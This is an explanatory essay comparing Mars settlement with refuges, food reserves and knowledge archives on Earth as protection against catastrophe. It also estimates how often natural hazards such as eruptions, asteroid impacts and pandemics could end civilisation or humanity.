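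Sandberg answered the charge of cowardice with an example from the coast of Japan, where old stones mark how far past tsunamis reached. He argued that villagers who move uphill of the stones are not ignoble, even if their neighbours find them overcautious. Abandoning other people would be ignoble, but he did not think the Mars plans would do that. The first settlers would face more danger than the people they left behind, and he expected them to be the most driven and risk-tolerant people rather than the most brilliant.

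Even if Mars did become a rich enclave full of talented people, he argued, everyone would still gain from belonging to a species less likely to die out. A surviving Mars could also send relief to Earth after a disaster that ended civilisation there, though the relief would be slow because launch opportunities come 26 months apart. He estimated that the total risk to humanity would fall by at least half if both worlds faced the same yearly risk, which is an optimistic assumption for a young settlement.

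Sandberg's most useful point is that avoiding or controlling a hazard may do more good than a refuge but usually works against only that hazard, while a refuge can also help against dangers nobody has considered. In an invented example, the risk of extinction is 1% a century, made up of five separate dangers of 0.2% each, one of them unknown. Eliminating one of the known dangers lowers the total to 0.8%. A refuge that works half the time, whatever the danger, lowers it to 0.5%, but one that works a tenth of the time lowers it only to 0.9%. In this example, a refuge has to work at least a fifth of the time to match the removal of one danger, and an unfinished settlement would not work at all.

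Sandberg concluded that space refuges are "not crazy", but that it is "somewhat unclear" whether they are the best use of the money. Refuges on Earth would cost far less than settling Mars, though Mars is more isolated. The long voyage acts as a quarantine, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. Space refuges were neglected because they had seemed impossible to build, and he credited Musk with trying to change that. In an appendix, he suggested that working out what to do for the long term might deserve higher priority for now than settling Mars, and that people should meanwhile reduce the larger and more obvious risks. His view of what to fund first is therefore close to the Weinersmiths'.

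If The Economist is right that wars and pandemics cannot kill everyone, a space settlement has little to protect humanity from, but preventing wars and pandemics is just as valuable because they can still kill billions.

### Settlement on condition that it helps Earth

In *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle*, Luca Lo Sapio (2026), a philosopher at the University of Turin, tries to reconcile space settlement with preventing catastrophes on Earth. He argues that humanity may be the only self-aware intelligence in the universe and that, since nobody knows, it is prudent to act as if its survival matters and put off extinction as long as reasonably possible. But people must survive the near future to reach the far future, and for that they need Earth. He concludes that a society may invest in settlement as a spare system, like the backups in a nuclear plant, so long as doing so strengthens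 its care for Earth. He regards such investment as permissible, and sometimes prudent, but not as a duty.

A programme has to pass four tests, and failing one is enough to rule it out:

- The sponsoring state or group of funders meets a minimum standard of sustainability at home, including real policies that fit the Paris climate agreement, and does not use space spending as an excuse to weaken them.
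- The programme brings measurable benefits on Earth, with targets set in advance, independent audits and the option of suspending the money.
- Its official communications never present another world as a replacement for Earth or describe collapse here as inevitable.
- It respects international space law, including the ban on national claims to territory. Lo Sapio also uses the 1979 Moon Agreement as a benchmark, which treats resources in space as the common heritage of humankind.

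Lo Sapio proposes Artemis as a trial of the principle. NASA would have to assess the programme's effects on climate goals, on civilian technology and on how the public sees the ecological crisis, and each new phase would go ahead only if the programme still met the standards. He does not assess Artemis himself, but on a strict reading it fails. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and has never joined the Moon Agreement. NASA's many spin-off technologies would not satisfy the second test unless someone had set targets for them and could stop the funding. The third test is the easiest for NASA, which presents Artemis mainly as science and exploration. It would be harder for Musk, whose case for Mars rests on an extinction event that he expects sooner or later.

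The verdict shows a gap in the principle. Its first test measures climate and sustainability policy, so a government could pass without surveying asteroids or storing food, and still be allowed to build a Moon city. The test would also bar a country that neglects Earth from building a settlement, although neglect makes a catastrophe more likely and a working hedge more valuable. Lo Sapio accepts this because he thinks a backup tempts people to take less care of Earth. That may be true, but he offers no measurements of the effect, and the case for his strictest conditions depends on its size.

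## The case for shelters and food reserves on Earth

Some catastrophes will happen despite every attempt to prevent them. Nobody can yet stop a large volcanic eruption, and a neutral country cannot stop a nuclear war between two others. Many researchers therefore favor preparing to survive such events on Earth. Food reserves and emergency food production could keep billions alive. A refuge would protect far fewer, perhaps a hundred people in a bunker or a few million on an island, but they could survive even if everyone else died.

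A refuge on Earth can be far smaller than a self-sufficient settlement in space, because the people who leave it will have air to breathe and can farm with hand tools once the weather recovers. Estimates of the number of people needed range from tens to hundreds, compared with the Weinersmiths' estimate of a million for Mars. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green cite ecological studies that suggest a minimum of about 50 people in the short term and 500 in the long term. Green is the ethicist whose 2019 article argued for settling space quickly.

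### What a refuge has to do

A refuge has to isolate its people from the catastrophe, sustain them until it is safe to leave, and equip them to rebuild.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes a standard of surface-independence, or complete isolation from Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. It would protect its residents from the catastrophe and from desperate survivors outside. But isolation creates engineering problems. For example, an underground refuge would overheat unless its builders piped the heat from people and machines into groundwater, rock or ice.

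Food is the main difficulty in keeping people alive in a refuge. Stockpiles take up space, and crops need light, though they also clean the air. Chemical synthesis takes less energy than growing food, but the results may be unpleasant to eat. The refuge needs seeds, tools and a library for rebuilding, and enough people to found a new population. Baum and colleagues also want people living there at all times, since a catastrophe may come without warning. They don't rule out refuges in space, and suggest cutting the cost by adding them to missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce.

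### Jebari's shelter against unknown dangers

The Swedish philosopher Karim Jebari makes the best-known case for a purpose-built shelter. In *Existential Risks* (2014), he focuses mainly on extinction events that nobody has foreseen, and borrows two methods that engineers use against failures they cannot predict. One is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can bear 100 tons, the engineer limits the load to 50 or even 10. Jebari thinks humanity's large population and spread over most of the land already give it a safety factor. The other method is the safety barrier, a backup that works even if every other defence has failed. He proposes underground refuges as barriers.

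Each refuge would hold about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40. They would be chosen by lottery, as for jury service, and would serve for about a year alongside a small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners. Newcomers would spend several weeks in quarantine. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms and fish tanks for decades, and a store of frozen embryos would add genetic variety. The refuge would also hold solar panels, machine tools and manuals, because people have already used up most of the easily reached coal and oil.

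Jebari estimates the cost of a refuge by comparing it to an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and cost about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost $20 billion. He scales up an estimate for a four-person Moon base to get $700 billion for a colony of 80, plus $150 billion a year to run it. Both figures are rough, and rockets have become cheaper since. But building on the Moon would have to become 35 times cheaper to match a $20 billion refuge, and the lunar figure leaves out the industry the colony would need to be self-sufficient.

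### How often a refuge would decide the outcome

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviews the catastrophes that researchers had proposed and asks when a refuge would make the difference. He treats building one as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. If any of these conditions fails, there is no special reason to build the refuge.

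For many catastrophes, at least one part of the case for refuges fails. A hostile AI would kill the people in the refuge too. An earthquake or a hurricane would leave most of the world intact. Supernovae and climate change could damage the environment for longer than anyone can stay in a refuge. Beckstead found only two proposed events in which people in a refuge might be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the use of cobalt-cased nuclear weapons, whose fallout would stay deadly for years. He doubted that either could reach everyone outside the refuge.

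Large impacts and eruptions belong to another group of catastrophes, in which most people survive the event but then face famine. A refuge would hold only a tiny part of the world's remaining food. It could still matter if there were enough food worldwide for some people to live, but they fought over it or shared it so evenly that everyone starved. Even then, others might do as well as the people in the refuge. An armed group might hold a grain elevator, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live without industry. Beckstead thought that after a collapse, a refuge might contribute an organised group with food, tools and skills in one place.

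He concluded that refuges would probably do less good than preventing pandemics and nuclear war, adding to general stocks of food and skills, or learning to expand food production quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014), a funder's note on an earlier version of his research, calls that version's conclusion "relatively pessimistic".

Beckstead also doubts that refuges would help much against unknown dangers, since they help against so few of the known ones. That is a reasonable starting point, but his list counts an alien invasion and an engineered pandemic equally, though the pandemic is far more plausible. If such pandemics make up much of the risk of extinction, refuges are worth more than the list suggests. His test applies equally to space settlements, because a town on Mars is no more necessary than a bunker if enough people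 on Earth survive to rebuild.

### Bunkers, submarines and islands

No single kind of refuge protects against every hazard. The table compares five kinds, based on work by Beckstead, Jebari, Turchin and Green, and Jehn and colleagues.

| Refuge | How long people could stay | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss public shelters | About 4.5 months on stored food | Blast and fallout | Famines that last for years |
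| Jebari's permanently occupied shelter | Decades, if its farm works | Fallout, pandemics, long famines | Social conflict, intruders, breakdowns |
| Nuclear submarine | More than 90 days | War, fallout, disease | Little room for food; needs a port |
| Small remote island | Indefinitely, if it is fertile | Pandemics, distant wars | Tsunamis, storms, too few people |
| Large island nation | Indefinitely for food, less for machinery | Pandemics, lost sunlight | Imported fuel and parts |

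Turchin and Green suggest combining submarine and island refuges. They had earlier proposed refitting nuclear submarines as refuges, and a remote island with a bunker would give the crew somewhere to land and start again. The island should be thousands of kilometres from large settlements, with a harbour, fertile soil, a population of 100 to 1,000 and preferably a mountain at least a kilometre high to escape tsunamis. Earth has about a million islands, but few meet all these conditions. Turchin and Green think adequate shelters on Earth could handle most of the catastrophes that people could survive in a temporary refuge on the Moon or Mars. The exceptions they give are very large impacts, irreversible extreme warming, and many lethal diseases circulating for a long time.

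Larger islands can preserve more of modern life. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people. Newshub's *New Zealand could save humanity from extinction level pandemic* (2019) reported that Australia came first and New Zealand second on measures of population, location, resources and society.

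COVID-19 then provided a partial test. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places 194.3, even though islands tended to be worse prepared on paper. Places with land borders can also keep infections low. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams of two such places, China and Western Australia. From March 2020 to January 2022, China had an estimated 1,358 cases per 100,000 people and the United States 98,556. Ships and lorries kept delivering goods throughout, but they might stop in a pandemic deadly enough to keep their crews at home.

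*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) examines which islands could keep a technological society going through a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson took each island nation's food production, reduced it by the losses that a crop model predicted, and kept the nations that could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. They then compared the islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing and social cohesion. Only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed the food test in the most severe scenario, in which the United States, Russia and China lost at least 97% of their food production. Australia could have fed tens of millions of extra people.

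New Zealand would have food, but it might not be able to deliver it. It imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only oil refinery. Nearly all its food travels by road, and it also depends on imports for tyre rubber, valves and lubricating oil. Boyd and Wilson think that losing trade could send the country back to something like eighteenth-century farming. In The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), Wilson said that New Zealanders would have enough to eat even if crops fell by 61%, but he worried about "a false security". The country's frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone at current levels, but Boyd and Wilson also count the milk and meat that New Zealand now exports. In a University of Otago release on the study, the researchers said they knew of no national plan for such a catastrophe and no decision on who would get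 rations first.

### Food when sunlight fails

After a large eruption, an impact or a nuclear war, sunlight could take years to recover, and everyone outside a refuge would need food until it did. Stored food can cover only the beginning of that period. Turyshev assumes that each settler eats 226 kilograms of dry food a year. At that rate, the world's 8.2 billion people need about 1.9 billion tonnes a year. The world's cereal stocks are roughly 0.9 billion tonnes, enough for about six months if everyone shared them and nobody fed grain to animals. A five-year reserve would take more than three years of the world's cereal harvests. Stocks therefore have to last until new kinds of food production start.

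Seaweed is one of the fastest options. It grows on ropes in the sea and needs no farmland, and surface cooling after a nuclear war would bring up nutrients from deeper water. A 2024 modelling study by Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated that tropical seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand in about 9 to 14 months. That total includes animal feed and biofuel, because the iodine in seaweed limits how much people can safely eat.

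Greenhouses keep out cold and frost, so they would help most in the tropics, where the weakened sunlight might still be enough for crops. Growing food under lamps is much harder. A person who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day uses about 107 watts. If lamp-grown crops turn 1% of the electricity into food energy, which is plausible, each person needs almost 11 kilowatts. Feeding everyone this way would take more than 20 times the electricity the world now generates. But Jebari's 150 people would need only 1.6 megawatts, well within the output of a small reactor.

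Factories can make food without growing new crops, using existing plant material or natural gas. Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest. Enzymes can split it into sugar, and paper mills already separate cellulose from wood, so engineers could convert some mills to produce sugar. Other factories could feed natural gas to bacteria that live on methane, then dry the bacteria into a protein-rich powder. Jehn and colleagues point out that countries with chemical or fermentation industries could start soonest, if they had designs ready and knew how to build quickly.

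People also need nutrients beyond calories. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* combined low-cost foods of this kind, all based on current technology, into diets for a severe nuclear winter. The researchers found that these diets would cause no life-threatening deficiency if production grew quickly and the foods reached everyone.

Meeting that condition may be harder than the chemistry. The best waters for seaweed are mostly in the Pacific, so other regions would depend on shipping, and governments short of food tend to ban exports. Cold could also damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude, according to Jehn and colleagues. A volcanic winter would leave most ports, mills and gas plants standing, but a nuclear war could destroy many of them, so these foods are a better defence against natural losses of sunlight than against a war between industrial powers. They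 are also the only measure in this group that could save billions of people rather than a small number of survivors.

### What advocates of settlement say in reply

Advocates of settlement can answer that every refuge on Earth shares the planet's atmosphere and could be drawn into its wars. Jebari concedes that the distance a space settlement would have "cannot be achieved on this planet". Armies could attack a bunker if they discovered its location. Even Australia, the strongest candidate in most comparisons, is a military ally of the United States and hosts American-linked intelligence stations that an enemy might target. As Sandberg argued, an attacker would need interplanetary weapons to reach Mars.

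A refuge on Earth is also hard to keep sealed. If Jebari's shelter changes its crew once a year, and a new disease spreads unnoticed for two months and can get past quarantine, there is a one in six chance that the crew change falls within those two months and lets the disease in. Two shelters that changed crews six months apart could not both be infected this way, but each extra shelter needs another 150 volunteers or conscripts a year. People inside might also open the door too early to look for their families. Jebari suggests a temporary lock triggered by a crash in world share prices, or a rule that a majority must vote to leave, but admits that nobody knows what would work.

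Staffing may be the more serious weakness. A shelter earns no money and a year underground is dull for its crew, so a government could easily close it after a few decades without a catastrophe. Settlers on Mars would stay in their refuge because it was their home. But they would have the same problems growing food in a sealed space and living in close confinement, with less room for error. In the 1990s, eight people spent two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. They went hungry and split into factions, and oxygen ran so low that the managers had to pump more in, whereas a Mars settlement would have no breathable air outside to draw on.

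### Archives of knowledge off Earth

A cheaper proposal is to store knowledge in space without relying on space to keep anyone alive. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) suggests a data store on the Moon that would also record the events leading up to the disaster, like an aircraft's black box. It would hold 30 million books, 84.5 million journal articles, 540,000 films, satellite images and the genomes of known species. By the paper's estimates, this comes to about 10.7 petabytes, four-fifths of it genomes. It would fit on about 360 hard disks of 30 terabytes each, weighing perhaps 250 kilograms before shielding and power.

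Lasers on Earth would then send updates. The authors assume a link of 622 megabits per second, which NASA has achieved from the Moon to Earth, but its 2013 experiment reached only 20 megabits per second from Earth to the Moon. Even that slower link, running continuously, would carry about 79 terabytes a year, nearly twice the volume of new books, articles and films.

Ensuring that the archive has readers is the harder problem. Ezell and colleagues intend it for settlers already on the Moon, so it does not have to last for thousands of years or send anything back to Earth. The archive would have no readers if the settlers died when deliveries stopped, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would still depend on the settlers being self-sufficient.

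Elon Musk took up the idea on 1 December 2026 in the first episode of *God Coded*, a programme from the American magazine *Tablet*. He proposed keeping perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026). He feared a new dark age like the one he said followed the fall of Rome, when western Europe lost some of its engineering skills. InternetUA calls this account a simplification because crafts and engineering kept developing in many places. Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that he named natural disasters, a world war and uncontrolled AI as threats.

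Accounts differ on how Musk would store the knowledge. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes durable physical records, engraved in stone or something similar, while InternetUA reports that he has not explained what medium he would use. Engraved records could outlast any settlement, but survivors on Earth would need a spacecraft to fetch them, and by the time they could fly to the Moon they would already have recovered most of what they had lost. An archive that broadcast its contents would be easier to use, though survivors would still need a working receiver and need to know where to point it.

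If a collapse leaves survivors on Earth, archives on Earth are more useful than archives in space. The Memory of Mankind project already stores ceramic tablets in a salt mine. Ezell and colleagues object that a catastrophe could reach even remote archives, and that survivors might not know they exist. Keeping many copies in ordinary towns would largely solve both problems.

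## How likely natural catastrophes are to end civilisation or humanity

The two-world calculation used a 1% chance per century that a planet loses its whole population. That is almost certainly too high for natural hazards on Earth. Modern humans have survived for at least 2,000 centuries, and the chance of doing so at a 1% risk per century is about two in a billion. Toby Ord gives this argument in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

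### What the survival record shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this reasoning into a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including those that nobody has discovered. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, which for small values is simply the chance of extinction in any one year. The probability that a species lasts at least t years is then

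P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the species' total lifespan. If μ is very low, survival to the present is almost certain. If μ is high, it is a fluke. One of their tests excludes any rate that would make humanity's survival so far less than a tenth as likely as a rate near zero would. With t = 200,000 years, the limit is

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln 10 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

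That is about 1 in 870 a century. A much more cautious test, which excludes only rates that would have given humanity a one-in-a-million chance or less of surviving this long, gives a limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. This figure is less secure because it treats the survival of a genus as if it were the survival of one species, and several human species died out.

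All these figures are ceilings, and the true rate could be far lower.

However, only species that have survived can study their own past. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will find a long record of survival no matter how dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling both extinction and the arrival of science as chance events, and counting only the histories in which science comes first. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and take a million years to develop science. The few that succeed will be those that did so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of low risk. In the simplest version of the model, the correction raises the upper limit on extinction risk from 1 in 87,000 a year to at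 most about 1 in 53,000.

The objection holds only if science cannot develop early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist anywhere would find a record at least that long and could learn nothing from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible because human development has varied so much. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This variation is weaker evidence about science, because science depended on farming and towns, which nobody had until after the last ice age.

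Other species provide a better check, because people could still be here to study them if they had died out. The highest of several estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year for a typical species. Extinct relatives of modern humans lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both sets of figures imply a yearly extinction risk well below the limit.

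The method covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Baum objects that it ignores how old hazards interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note. Air travel, for example, makes natural diseases more dangerous. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as their most cautious limit allows.

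The method also covers only extinction. For nearly all of those 200,000 years, humans had no cities, power grids or grain markets, so the survival of hunter-gatherers is no evidence of how often nature could bring down an industrial civilisation. Estimating that risk requires examining each hazard separately.

### Asteroid and comet impacts

Small impacts are far more common than large ones. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, found that an impact by an object of 140 metres or more is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. An impact of that size could devastate a region.

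*Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) estimates that an object over 420 metres passes as close to Earth as the asteroid Apophis will in 2029 once every 4,620 years, with an uncertainty of 720 years. Earlier researchers had estimated once every 7,500 years. Most such objects miss Earth, and the newer figures imply an impact about once every 160,000 years.

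According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, asteroids at least 1 kilometre across hit Earth once every 500,000 years on average, and those at least 5 kilometres across once every six million years. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of the asteroids over 1 kilometre, which lowers the estimated chance that one will hit in the coming century from the long-run average of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000.

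The number of deaths from an asteroid impact is much harder to estimate than the frequency of impacts. Some researchers think a 1-kilometre asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. Baum considers the effects so uncertain that he would count any asteroid over 100 metres as a possible cause of a global catastrophe. Most deaths would come from hunger, so the toll would depend on how much dust and soot stayed in the air and how much food people had stored. Impacts that block enough light to severely disrupt plant growth happen about once every 15 million years. Ord thinks another 10-kilometre asteroid, like the one that struck Chicxulub, would threaten human extinction, though some researchers expect groups of people to survive.

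### Volcanic eruptions

Large eruptions are more frequent than impacts of similar energy, at least over periods shorter than 100,000 years, as Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer found in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (2004). Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass it throws out, and each step up the scale means ten times as much mass. Tambora was about magnitude 7. A supereruption is magnitude 8 or more, at least a trillion tonnes.

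*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that eruptions of at least magnitude 7 happen every 1,200 years on average, with a 95% range of 680 to 2,100. For supereruptions it estimates 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000. Mason and colleagues had previously estimated 45,000 years or more between supereruptions. The newer estimate is shorter mainly because it allows for old eruptions hidden by erosion and later deposits. Four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 are on record for the past 100,000 years, and the pattern of smaller ones suggests that about eight more are undiscovered.

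Ice cores provide a separate count of large eruptions, because sulfur from them settles on Greenland and Antarctica and annual snowfall buries it. In *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism* (2022), Lin, Svensson and colleagues examined ice from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago and found 69 eruptions that released more sulfur than Tambora, or 1.6 every thousand years. At that rate, the chance of another in the next century is about 15%. This is close to the 1 in 6 that Cassidy and Mani give in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, and nearly twice the 8% implied by Rougier and colleagues' figure for magnitude 7. Magnitude measures erupted mass, but sulfur matters more for famine, and some eruptions release much more of it than others of the same mass.

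These averages don't predict when the next event will happen. Yellowstone's three largest eruptions were 2.08 million, 1.3 million and 631,000 years ago. USGS's *Is Yellowstone overdue for an eruption?* calls an average of the two intervals between them meaningless. Even on that average, the next such eruption would be about 100,000 years away, although people have called Yellowstone overdue.

Estimates of deaths from volcanic winters are rough. *Volcanic winters have happened before*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a 20% chance per century of volcanic cooling of more than 1 °C on land and an average of about 200,000 deaths a year, mostly from milder events with cooling of 1 to 4 °C. That is 20 million deaths a century. With one such event every five centuries on average, a typical event would kill about 100 million people, or a little over 1% of humanity. The modern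 economy might make matters worse, because breakdowns in trade and in supplies of fertiliser, fuel and machinery could by themselves cut harvests of staple crops by up to 40%, according to *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*.

A supereruption could put billions at risk, but scientists disagree about how much it would cool the planet. Estimates have ranged from 2 to 8 °C, and a NASA team has since cast doubt on severe cooling, the science writer Sally Younger reports. Supereruptions occur on average once every 17,000 years, so *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen. This makes it unlikely that most supereruptions kill everyone, though it does not prove that people would survive the next one.

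Flood basalts, outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are the volcanic events most strongly linked to extinction. They probably played a significant part in three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

### Toba and the supposed bottleneck

The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that people have lived through. Newer evidence is mostly against some researchers' theory that it caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out humanity. The theory had seemed to explain signs in human DNA of a *bottleneck*, a period when very few people were having children.

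*Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the region around Lake Chala in eastern Africa cooled modestly after the eruption and suffered a severe drought that lasted less than two years. The lake's mud forms one dark layer and one light layer a year. The light layers consist mostly of diatoms, microscopic algae that bloom when cool, windy weather stirs the lake. Toba's ash is a band only 0.3 millimetres thick, with an unusually thick layer of diatoms just above it, followed by a thin, faint layer from the next rainy season. The evidence comes from one lake, but that lake lies in the part of Africa where the near-extinction supposedly happened, and earlier climate records were too coarse to separate one year from the next.

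Other evidence supports this. People in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba eruption, and most great apes show no bottleneck at that time. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* found declines in human numbers between 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, but they varied widely between populations. The breeding population fell to 74% of its peak among the ancestors of the Khoisan of southern Africa, to 31% among those of the Yoruba of West Africa, and to 8% or 9% among those of Europeans and Asians. The small size of the groups that left Africa explains this pattern better than a worldwide disaster does. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) found a severe bottleneck in one ancestral population, but it happened about 1.5 million years ago, far too early for Toba to have caused it.

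Toba may have caused local disasters. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record there from 80,000 to 60,000 years ago and suggests that Toba may have helped cause it, though a gap that long is hard to attribute to one eruption. After a later eruption in Japan, 7,300 years ago, the population collapsed in areas next to the volcano but grew in some other nearby areas, according to *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan*.

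Toba is therefore no longer good evidence that an eruption can bring humanity close to extinction. It is also a poor guide to how many people a similar eruption would kill today, because small bands of foragers could move and change their diet, while eight billion people now depend on harvests.

### Natural pandemics

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which today would be 80 to 410 million people. Diseases have killed a much larger share of populations with no previous exposure to them. By one estimate, epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, though many peoples survived.

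To cause extinction by itself, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this, though natural disease might contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

It is hard to say how often to expect a pandemic like that of 1918, because crowding, travel and medicine have all changed since then. Some of these changes raise the risk and others lower it. Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected the first to take at least a couple of years.

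### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

A supernova, the explosion of a star, could destroy the ozone layer if it happened within about 65 light-years of Earth. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025), a count of the hot, massive stars near the Sun, estimates that a supernova happens that close about once every 400 million years. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow, intense beam of radiation that can do similar damage from much farther away, but only if it points at Earth. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) estimates that bursts strong enough to cause a mass extinction occur every 100 million years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use an older estimate of 170 million years.

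A gamma-ray burst would do less harm directly than through the changes it caused in the atmosphere and food chains. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) argues that complex species could survive these changes. People could shelter from ultraviolet light indoors, but they could not easily shelter their crops. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people would die.

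### Ord's estimates and the objections to them

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000, and rated volcanoes as 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets combined. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. On these figures, human-made risk is more than 1,600 times the natural risk.

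Ord revisited four of the risks in February 2024, but not natural hazards. He thought that the risk had fallen for climate change and risen for nuclear war, while the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much.

His two kinds of estimate rest on very different evidence. The natural figure is close to the upper limit from the two-million-year record of *Homo*, which is 1 in 8,700 a century. However, his figure also covers natural disasters that would leave survivors but end civilisation for good, and that record cannot rule those out. The human-made figures are largely judgement, because there is no long record to base them on. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear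 war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, as they assume, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Most of the argument depends on that assumption.

In a discussion of the forum post *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, the volcanologist Mike Cassidy said that Ord's numbers "have very little meaning in the real world" because they treat each risk in isolation. He doesn't think an eruption would ever be the only cause of extinction, but he thinks one could leave the world hungry, divided and at war, and so less able to survive a later catastrophe.

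That is a fair criticism of the estimate for volcanoes, but it doesn't make natural risk larger overall. If an eruption leads to extinction only through a nuclear war, preventing the war or the famine would prevent the extinction. Ord's ranking would also hold despite large errors, since natural risk would have to be more than a thousand times higher than he thinks to match the total human-made risk.

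### What this means for settlement

The table compares the hazards over a century. The chances are based on long-run averages, except for the 1-kilometre asteroid's, which is based on what surveys have already found.

| Event | Chance per century | Possible toll |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 eruption, or one with more sulfur than Tambora | 1 in 12 to 1 in 7 | Perhaps 100 million, from famine |
| Pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 | Unclear | 80 to 410 million, from disease |
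| Supereruption | About 1 in 170 (1 in 480 to 1 in 50) | Up to billions, from famine |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 1 in 120,000 | Disputed; mostly from famine |
| Start of a flood basalt | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 | Possibly everyone, over a very long time |
| Extinction-level gamma-ray burst | About 1 in a million | Unknown; ozone loss and crop failure |
| Supernova within 65 light-years | 1 in 4 million | Unknown; ozone loss and crop failure |

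An eruption that kills 100 million people is therefore about a thousand times as likely as a natural event that kills everyone, even if Ord's 1 in 10,000 consists entirely of extinction risk. A settlement on Mars would save almost nobody from the eruption. Even a perfect settlement would lower the risk of human extinction from natural events by at most 1 in 10,000 a century, which is a hundredth of the benefit in the earlier example that assumed 1%.

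Expected deaths support the same conclusion. A 1 in 10,000 chance per century of losing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820,000 expected deaths a century, compared with 20 million from volcanic cooling. Food reserves and emergency crops that halved the volcanic toll would save an average of ten million people a century. Stopping outbreaks early would also reduce deaths from pandemics. Counting future generations could make extinction the larger expected loss.

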